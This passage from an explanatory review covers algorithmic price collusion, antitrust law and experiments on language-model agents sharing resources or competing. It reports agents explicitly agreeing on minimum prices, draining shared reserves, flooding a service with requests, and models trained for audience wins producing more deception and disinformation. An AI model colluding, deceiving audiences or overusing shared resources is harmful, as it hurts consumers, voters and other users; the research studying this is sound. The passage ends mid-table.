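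Such one-sided pairs were probably rare in the original experiment, because fewer than 5 per cent of the forced price cuts were profitable. The two sellers were interchangeable, so in a one-sided pair the experimenters would have forced the cut on the seller that could cut without being punished about half of the time, and that cut would usually have been profitable.

### High prices without threats

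Economists have usually assumed that sellers who keep prices high are either threatening each other or failing to maximise their profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina et al., 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when sellers do neither.

In their simplest model, two sellers have no costs, and a buyer who will pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper one. If prices move in steps of 0.01, no Nash equilibrium includes a price above 0.02. The first seller uses a learning algorithm with vanishing regret. The second ignores the first and draws its price in every round from a fixed distribution.

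Suppose the second seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the first charges p, the second's price is higher with probability 1 − p, so the first makes the sale that often and earns p(1 − p) on average. That is highest at p = 0.5, so the first seller learns to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. The second makes a sale when its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 per round. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, many times the competitive price.

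The second seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose the probability that its price exceeds p is c/p for every p between some number c and 1. The first seller then earns p × c/p = c at every price in this range, so it gains nothing by charging less. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice. The second seller then makes the sale whenever its price is lower, earning c ln(1/c) on average. This is highest when c is 1/e, where each seller earns about 0.37 per round and the buyer pays about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found matching values when they computed the best distribution for lists of up to 200 prices.

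The second seller cannot be making a threat, because its prices never depend on what the first seller does. The first seller runs a standard algorithm for raising its own profit. In any one round, the second could earn more by charging slightly less than the first, but if it did this regularly, the first would learn to charge less too.

The strongest version of the result uses swap regret, which extends internal regret by letting the learner replace all its actions at once instead of one. If the first seller's swap regret vanishes, the second seller can earn almost as much from its best fixed distribution as from any algorithm. Neither seller can then gain noticeably by changing its algorithm, so the pair of algorithms is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

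The first seller follows prices down only when a lower price earns it more, as any competitive seller would. This arguably has the same effect as a threat, but a ban on threats broad enough to cover it would also ban ordinary competition.

The high prices depend on the difference between the two sellers. If both have vanishing swap regret, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the same happens in their simplest model when both use common no-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, suggests that regulators could require sellers to use algorithms that provably reach the competitive equilibrium. But if only some sellers comply, the others can raise prices by ignoring the compliant sellers' prices.

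*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes a related idea, adversarial collusion, in which one firm raises profits for every seller by exploiting regularities in its competitors' pricing algorithms. The competitors have little reason to respond because they gain too. The firms don't need to agree on anything, even which algorithms to use, so the practice is a problem for existing regulation.

### Language models with and without a private channel

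Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing experiment in which three to eight language-model agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents had a private channel, and in the first round one of them wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This is an agreement in the ordinary sense, although a court would have to decide whether to attribute it to the companies that deployed the agents.

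The experimenters then removed all direct channels between the agents. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but exact matching has at least three possible explanations.

Matching prices could be a result of competition. Sellers with the same costs who keep undercutting one another end up at the same price, close to cost. Identical prices are therefore suspicious only if they are also high. Anthropic reports that the prices matched, but not how far above the wholesale price they were.

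The agents could also have arrived at the same price separately, because copies of one model that face the same costs and read the same board may reason the same way. A market with several different models would help test this.

Finally, each agent could follow the others' prices as a policy, which might discourage cuts, depending on how quickly the agents respond. Suppose two agents with a unit cost of 10 both charge 15 and split 100 customers, so each earns 250 per round. If one cuts its price to 14.99 and the other matches it before anyone buys, the first agent gains nothing. If the other can match it only in the next round, the first agent serves all 100 customers once and earns 499, then earns 249.50 in each later round. It gains 249 in the first round and loses 0.50 in each round after that, so the cut is profitable unless the game lasts at least about 500 more rounds.

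In a game with simultaneous rounds, matching alone would not keep prices high. Prices would stay high only if the agents punished cuts more severely or failed to take an easy profit from undercutting. Forcing one agent to lower its price would help show which was happening. If the others dropped well below that price and later returned to the old one, that would be coordination in the economists' sense. If they only matched it and stayed there, they could just be competing. Giving the agents different costs would also help, because agents that were only competing would then have less reason to choose identical prices.

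### Tests an investigator can run

Price records alone rarely show why prices are high. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand the sellers' software and run it in a simulated copy of the industry, which they can't do with human managers.

In a forced-deviation test, the investigator makes one seller change its price and watches how the others react. If they cut their prices and the first seller loses money overall, it has a reason not to undercut them. If nobody reacts, threats are probably not keeping prices high. In Dou and colleagues' noisy market, for example, the lack of a reaction suggested a learning bias.

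Because some pairs are one-sided, the investigator should force each seller in turn to change its price, and look at individual runs as well as averages. den Boer and colleagues also recommend testing permanent changes and price rises. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge Epivent and Lambin's finding that the original Q-learners punished price rises as well as cuts. They call this puzzling but still regard it as genuine collusion, since some textbook punishment strategies do the same.

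Sivachandran and Paleja turn the reaction into a number. Let μ(a) be the probability that a seller charges price a after its rival has cooperated, and ν(a) the probability after its rival has undercut it. The total variation distance between the two is

½ Σ |μ(a) − ν(a)|

A seller that ignores its rival scores 0, and one that always charges 1.78 after its rival cooperates and 1.54 after its rival cuts its price scores 1. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if two sellers keep prices high through threats, the score must exceed a minimum that depends on the payoffs and the discount factor. A score of 0 therefore rules out threats as the reason prices stay high, but a high score doesn't prove that threats are the reason, because a competitive seller that follows market prices also reacts to cuts.

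Calvano and colleagues took sellers that had finished learning and paired them with new partners that had learned in other sessions. The profit score fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The fall shows that the high prices depended on what each pair had learned together.

This test can help identify a bias that each seller has on its own, since such a bias should persist when the seller's partner changes. It does not distinguish punishment from spontaneous coupling, because both depend on the same learners continuing to interact.

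An investigator can test whether sellers use past prices to punish price cuts by removing those prices from the information a seller receives and having it learn again from the start. It has to start over because its existing value estimates also record the past. If prices then fall to the competitive level, the sellers were probably using past prices to punish cuts, but if prices stay high, something else can sustain them.

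The result can depend on how the learners explore. Calvano and colleagues tested memoryless sellers with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Sellers that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost. Other sellers started with value estimates that were all too high, and explored only because disappointing results lowered those estimates one at a time. These sellers settled at much higher prices. An investigator who changes the exploration method along with the memory could therefore get a misleading answer.

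In earlier work, Hartline and colleagues proposed auditing each seller's swap regret with data collected while the algorithm is in use. The audit doesn't require access to the software, but the auditor has to estimate what other prices would have earned.

Two sellers that punish each other's price cuts and both charge 1.78 would fail. With the rival's price held fixed, each could have earned about 0.03 more per period by charging 1.62. Sellers that keep prices high through coupling would fail too, since they also pass up profitable cuts. In the example without threats, the learner would pass but its unresponsive rival would fail, because the rival earns 0.37 per round when it could have earned nearly 1 by always charging slightly less than the learner. An audit must therefore cover every seller in the market.

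A seller can fail the audit because of incompetence as well as collusion, since either can cause high regret. If every seller passes, prices should be close to competitive in the models that Hartline and colleagues study. Ten optimisers that overuse a shared service would also pass, since they have no regret.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues say the courts require overt communication. In practice, a court can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but similar high prices are not enough by themselves. Two sellers whose algorithms separately learned to punish price cuts have not made an agreement.

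European Union law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so firms can break the law by knowingly cooperating instead of competing, even without a formal deal. But it still allows each firm to adapt independently to what its competitors do. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Independent learning by AI systems would often be a plausible explanation for such prices.

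Recent US cases and statutes have focused on pricing software that competitors share. Sivachandran and Paleja recount that the Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its product helped landlords coordinate rent increases. California and New York both passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025.

California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law is limited to housing and targets landlords who set rents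 with software that gathers data from several property owners and recommends prices to them.

These laws could apply to competitors that use the same pricing service. They do not clearly apply to sellers that run separate algorithms and learn to punish one another, to coupled learners, or to a seller that raises prices by ignoring a rival that uses a no-regret algorithm.

Hartline and colleagues think the new laws are wrong to try to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. In their view, learning creates such communication even when nobody is colluding. The two assistants that alternate between morning and afternoon jobs are a simple example, because each can predict from the history of play what the other will do. Hartline and colleagues prove that for a broad class of learners, there are games in which learning with vanishing swap regret always creates useful information of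 this kind. A rule that banned all implicit communication would therefore also ban some of the algorithms that lead to competitive prices when every seller uses them.

The argument is stronger against a general requirement that algorithms be independent than against California's law, which is about shared algorithms. The theorem also relies on games constructed for the proof. Hartline and colleagues note that in some standard pricing games, common learning algorithms do converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no such information remains.

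## What happens when language-model agents share a resource or compete?

The learners in the pricing experiments started with no knowledge of the market and adapted by trial and error. The model behind a language-model agent usually stays fixed throughout an experiment. The agent reads the rules and the current state as text, and its behaviour comes mostly from its training and prompt. Researchers can ask the agent to pursue its own interest, but they still have to check whether its choices serve that interest.

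### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind, a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can each catch 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock, or 120 tons each over a full 12-month run. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20 tons, because no fish are left to reproduce.

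In the fishing version and two similar ones, agents based on Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral 7B and both sizes of Llama 3 used up the shared resource immediately, collecting an average of 20 units each. The best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs.

GovSim agents could talk after each harvest, so these groups failed even with a chance to coordinate. When Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22 per cent. They also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most that every agent could catch without shrinking the stock. The resource then lasted about four months longer on average. This suggests that many agents had failed to work out the consequences of their catch, although the sentence also gave them a number to agree on.

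### Draining a shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed the conversation altogether. In their simulation, four copies of one model each manage a site that produces and uses electricity. Each site has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Storing the surplus in a battery still leaves the site 2.75 kWh short each night. To cover the shortfall, the model can draw on a shared reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or buy expensive power from the grid.

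The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. If it contains S, it regrows each day by

rS(1 − S/60)

where r is the regrowth rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty. Heavy use also slowly reduces the capacity.

Together, the four agents are short by 11 kWh a night. The researchers varied r so that this shortfall was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the fastest possible regrowth. At 1.2, the reserve can regrow at most 9.17 kWh a day, so the agents can preserve it if each gives up about 0.5 kWh a night.

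The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and warned it that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower future capacity for everyone, including itself. They did not ask it to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents saw the level of the reserve but not one another's requests, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

The main measure was the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half full at the end of each night, divided by the half-full level and averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means it never fell below half full, and a gap of 1 means it was always empty. Each figure below is an average of ten runs.

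| Model | Shortfall 0.8 × peak regrowth | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover the shortfall but overdrew it when regrowth could not. At the highest scarcity, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth, ranging from 1.04 for GPT to 1.48 for Gemini. The average reserve fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7, compared with rounds 8 to 12 at the milder level of scarcity. The reserve ended up practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents had to buy more than 93 per cent of their grid power in the second half of the run, so they paid for their early requests themselves.

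### Is the empty reserve an equilibrium?

Users of the shared service described earlier overuse it because that is each one's best response, and looking further ahead would not change this. The energy agents, however, will need the reserve again tomorrow, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back.

To find out how strong this reason is, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four purely selfish agents would do under the same rules. Each agent chose the policy that gave it the best service over time, given the others' policies. The result depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, a loss 14 rounds away counts about half as much as a loss now, and the agents never let the reserve fall below half full, even at the highest scarcity. With a factor of 0.90, the same loss counts less than a quarter as much as a loss now, and the agents drained the reserve, with gaps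 of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two levels of scarcity.

A planner maximising the whole group's service would have preserved the reserve at 0.90 too. An individual agent has to be more patient than the planner to preserve it, because the agent bears the whole loss from holding back but shares the benefit with three others.

Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the depletion. The groups look short-sighted, because the models' reserve gaps match those of selfish agents with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern, and they do not claim that the models contain such a discount factor.

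Grok's behaviour fits an even simpler rule: each agent covers its whole shortfall from the reserve every night until the reserve runs out. At the highest scarcity, under the simulation's formulas, this rule gives early requests of 1.11 times peak regrowth, an empty reserve in round 14 and a reserve gap of 0.58. Grok's averages were 1.11, round 14.3 and 0.576.

To distinguish this rule from impatience, the researchers added a condition in which the reserve regrew faster and demand was raised to match, keeping the ratio at 1.2. Selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193. The simple rule gives about 0.71, and Grok's gap was 0.717, so Grok's agents behaved as if they ignored the future of the reserve completely. GPT and Gemini each had a gap of 0.630, also far larger than impatience at 0.90 would explain.

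The calculation shows that selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.95 had a good equilibrium available. The search covered only policies that stay the same in every round, so this equilibrium may be only approximate. The same game could also have a bad equilibrium, so the calculation does not rule out that the depletion was one. To test whether the models were in a bad equilibrium, one would change a single agent's behaviour while the other three continued as before.

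At the highest scarcity, three agents that cover their whole shortfall draw 8.25 kWh a night. That leaves about 0.9 of the 9.17 kWh that can regrow, so the fourth agent would have to give up about 1.8 kWh every night to preserve the reserve alone, four times what it would give up if all four held back. If holding back alone is not worth it for that agent, the agents are in the position of the hare hunters, each of whom would switch if the others did. The researchers compared the overall paths of the reserve and did not test the models for this.

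The environment also helps keep the reserve empty, because an empty reserve does not regrow. It refills only if agents put in their own surplus, which the others can then draw out. It is therefore safer to call the depletion a "settled outcome" than an "equilibrium".

Better planning by each agent separately could solve the problem if the agents are misjudging their own interests, but not if they are in a true bad equilibrium. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the highest-scarcity condition with more reasoning effort, which helped only one of the three models. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's (0.394 to 0.463) and Grok's (0.576 to 0.581) did not improve.

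Johnson (2026) goes further in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, arguing that making agents more sophisticated can do harm. In groups of seven agents, diverse models and learning increased overload when the resource could serve fewer than about half of the group, and reduced it when the resource could serve more. This is weak evidence about current agents. The models were about the size of GPT-2, and the simplest group had an advantage because Johnson set each of its agents to request the resource with exactly the probability that would make average demand match capacity.

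Agents can waste a shared resource by underusing it as well as by overusing it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that agents can crowd onto one server and leave another idle.

### Strategies written as code

Calling a language model for every decision makes large groups expensive to study. Willis and colleagues instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then to turn it into a short program. The programs can play one another in groups of hundreds, and a developer can read them before using them. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked for half of the strategies to be "collective", using words such as "altruistic", and half to be "selfish", using words such as "opportunistic". This gave 9,216 programs for three games, each lasting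 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it. Contributions double, and all players share them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half of the players contribute. Players who do not contribute also keep 1.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a regrowing stock lightly or heavily. If everyone harvests a full stock heavily in one round, it never recovers.

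Players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous rounds, not which ones.

A typical selfish program from GPT shows how such a group can get stuck. In the public goods game, it defects in the first round. It also defects for two rounds after any round in which fewer than half of the others cooperated, and it defects permanently after two such rounds in a row. In a group of copies of this program, every copy defects in the first round and therefore in the second, which makes them all defect permanently.

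Willis and colleagues mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in groups of 4 to 256, and the results differed by model. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish, because its selfish programs were more likely to start by cooperating. Welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective programs dropped to around 40 per cent. In the common-pool game, the ranking reversed in large groups. With 64 players, Gemini's groups achieved only about half of the possible welfare even when every program was collective, while Claude's and GPT's collective programs still did well.

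The researchers then simulated 512 users who could change their assistant. In each generation, users played four games in random groups, and each then compared results with one random peer. The better the peer had done, the more likely the user was to copy the peer's model and attitude. The probability was 50 per cent if they had done equally well and about 73 per cent if the peer had done better by the largest possible margin, so imitation only moderately favoured success. A few users also switched at random.

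The table shows the population after about 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is scaled from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 per cent (the best).

| Game | Group size | Welfare | Collective users | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
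| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

The 23 per cent score in the collective-risk game is no better than if nobody had contributed. A group of 64 in which everyone defects scores 24 per cent rather than zero, because the worst possible result is for 31 players to contribute and just miss the target.

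Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance groupings. If half of the users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of collective users, who do well together and attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of collective users. The incentive to contribute also weakens as groups grow, because a player who contributes one unit to the public good gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The comparison therefore combines the effects of more players and a stronger temptation to defect.

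The end states in large groups are closer to a shared bad equilibrium than the drained reserve is. The optimisers here are the users, who switch to programs that have earned other users more. In the public goods game with 64 players, a user who switched alone to a contributing program would lose about 0.97 for every unit contributed, unless other programs responded by contributing too.

The population reached similar states when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four. Stronger imitation generally reduced the share of collective users further, and large groups did worse than small ones at every strength tested. The simulation leaves out real users' habits and switching costs, so its results are better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of how far it would go.

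### Do the agents adapt at all?

Copies of a model may do well when they play together even if the model doesn't understand the game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with another collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total at least 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p.

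If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. At p = 0 there is no loss to prevent, so contributing is dominated.

Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when the risk was zero.

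| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Same, when told that only own payoff matters | Groups reaching the target, all risk levels | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

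The best possible average payoff was 25.5. Gemini and Grok reached the target every time, but Grok's agents kept contributing long after the pool was full and had little left. Qwen's agents contributed steadily for nine rounds and then almost all stopped in the last one, so their groups missed a target they were about to reach.

Some of this may have happened because the original prompt never stated a player's goal. When the researchers used more neutral wording and told the agents that only their own cash mattered, most stopped paying at zero risk. But Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units when the risk was just 10 per cent. Only GPT moved from a low contribution at low risk (7.7) to the equal share at high risk (20.1). Strong risk aversion might explain paying 20 units to avoid a small risk, but it cannot explain the payments at zero risk. When Claude, Gemini and GPT were asked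 separately which plan had the higher average payoff, they mostly answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount. Strong risk aversion could account for this mismatch too, because a player can know that keeping the money pays more on average and still prefer the safer plan.

The models did no better with partners that followed fixed rules. They played the most profitable strategy in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 that strategy was to contribute the equal share. Several models reacted to their partners, for example by stopping once the pool was full, but they hardly reacted to the risk. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

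These results suggest that an agent's prompt and training can give it a default that it follows regardless of the incentives. In this game the default was to split the target equally, which looks like cooperation. The energy agents were instructed to keep their demand served, so covering each night's shortfall may have been a similar default, even though it looks like greed. Neither outcome shows that each agent was playing a best response to the others.

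Selection can still favour some defaults over others, and Huynh and colleagues found that which default wins depends on which agents are compared with each other. Within one game, an agent that contributes less than another always earns more if any savings survive. When a population consisted of a single group of six, imitation therefore favoured Qwen, which contributed least. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time under this selection, compared with 76 per cent when the researchers picked models at random.

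Huynh and colleagues found that in a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini's exact equal share at moderate and high risk. This qualifies Willis and colleagues' finding that large groups end up selfish but does not contradict it, because Willis and colleagues enlarged the group that plays each game, while Huynh and colleagues kept that group at six and enlarged the population around it.

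### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Agents that compete for an audience can harm it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win an audience's preference. A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, two campaign statements for a real candidate or two social media posts about a real news story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning texts. In a version called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

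El and Zou's summary reports that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Their detailed results show that the two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures from different models. The table below groups results by model and covers only the text feedback training method. Win rates are against the untrained model, so 50 per cent would be a tie. GPT-4o judged which messages were deceptive.

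| Contest | Model | Win rate | Deceptive messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Llama's sales figures correspond to an increase from about 23 to 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024. The large increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

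The simulated audience is the main limitation. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by life stories. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language increased again, but on average election disinformation did not change. They also asked real people to choose between pairs of product descriptions, and the trained Llama's version was preferred in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to its win rate in simulation. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that people would keep rewarding false claims, since real customers can check a product, return it and warn others.

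The sales contest is structured like a prisoner's dilemma between sellers. On Llama's figures, if only one seller trains its model, that seller wins 55.9 per cent of comparisons. If both do, each returns to winning 50 per cent, but customers face slightly more deception. Neither seller would want to go back alone, because its untrained model would win only 44.1 per cent.

Deception is part of the equilibrium only if models trained to compete honestly would win less often, and the experiment does not establish this. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in wins, while Llama's social media posts gained wins as disinformation fell. Training models to win while penalising deceptive messages would help to settle the question, but El and Zou leave that for future work.

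## Do copies of one model coordinate without communicating?

Copies of one language model often make the same choice without exchanging messages. This helps when they need to choose alike, as in a stag hunt, but hurts when they need to choose differently, as when two assistants compete for the same server. Many experiments with language-model agents use self-play, including the one in which four copies of a model drained their energy reserve, so the similarity between agents may explain part of the results.

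Behaviour can match by at least three routes:

- **Common cause.** Copies share weights, training data and often a prompt, so they react alike to the same situation.
- **Imitation.** An agent sees what others did and does the same.
- **Reasoning about a copy.** An agent expects a similar agent to choose as it does, and takes this into account when choosing.

Agents that behave alike because of a common cause are not coordinating in any of the senses described earlier, since they need not exchange messages, agree on anything or even know that the others exist. Agents that imitate one another need no agreement either, but they base their behaviour on what others did, which the strictest sense of "without coordination" rules out. If they see one another's work through a shared log, the log also functions much like a message channel. An agent that reasons about a copy of itself needs neither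 messages nor a record of past play. But it has to know something about its partner, and it chooses with the joint result in mind, so this is the closest of the three to what people usually call tacit coordination.

### Same model, same habits

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated the habits that copies share from their attempts to match each other's answers. They gave people and 16 language models open-ended prompts, such as naming a letter or a city. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as another participant of their kind, or for giving a different one.

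Every model matched a separate copy of itself more often than people matched each other, even when neither matching nor differing was rewarded. With a reward for matching, copies gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. With a reward for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

Copies of one model have trouble choosing different options because nothing distinguishes them, so they have no basis for deciding which copy should take which option. They can only randomise. Two copies that picked evenly among the 26 letters would match only 3.8 per cent of the time, but language models are poor at randomising. They did better when asked to list many valid answers first and then pick one at random. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the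 results.

Anthropic saw the same thing in larger tasks, as part of the study that included the pricing experiment. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a named line of work in a shared code repository) with the same name. Two agents picked at random from the 30 would therefore have chosen the same name at least 35 per cent of the time. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several separate runs gave their first story the same title. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Those agents could talk to one another, so this is not an example of matching without communication, but it does show that communication does not always prevent the problem.

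### How a small error becomes a system failure

Suppose 100 agents share a service, and each day every agent has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the situation and flooding the service with requests. On average, five agents make this error each day, and the service can cope with up to 19.

Suppose a service uses 100 agents, each of which errs on 5 per cent of days, and the service fails when 20 or more err on the same day. If the agents err independently, the chance of failure on a given day is about one in ten million. If they are copies that all err on the same days, an average of five still err each day, but the service fails on one day in 20. A developer who tested a single agent would find an error rate of 5 per cent in both cases.

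Anthropic's agents failed in this way when they managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

Being copies of one model may not fully explain why the agents ended up in the same state. If sending requests faster benefits each agent whatever the others do, as in the shared service, a group of different models could end up there too. Using the same model would then explain only why the agents got there so quickly and at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on the same model.

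### Different models make similar mistakes

Different models also tend to make the same errors, which limits the benefit of using them instead of copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

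Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. However many similar judges joined the panel, the figure could not exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some items are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

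Copies of one model are even less independent than different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between same-model forecasters, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Reducing the correlation may not reduce shared errors by much, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

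p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models err independently, how often both are wrong depends only on how accurate each one is. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, both are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent and 5 per cent of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their judgements from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

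### Four sellers, four models

The models in those tests answered fixed questions, and no model's result depended on another's answer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether using a variety of models makes a difference when each model's result does depend on what the others choose. Lee used the pricing model of Calvano and colleagues with four sellers instead of two. Each seller had a unit cost of 1, the one-shot Nash price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise their combined profit was 2.05. The sellers ran on low-cost Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models. They could see everyone's prices for the last 20 periods but could not send messages.

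Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. They had no past prices to react to, so the matching within each model reflects a common cause. This makes it more plausible that shared habits contributed to sellers matching prices to the penny in Anthropic's experiment. GPT and DeepSeek sellers opened at varying prices, so copies do not always act alike.

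Lee ran each line-up 20 times for 200 periods and scored profits on a scale where 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the cartel level. The figures cover the last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Profit score | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
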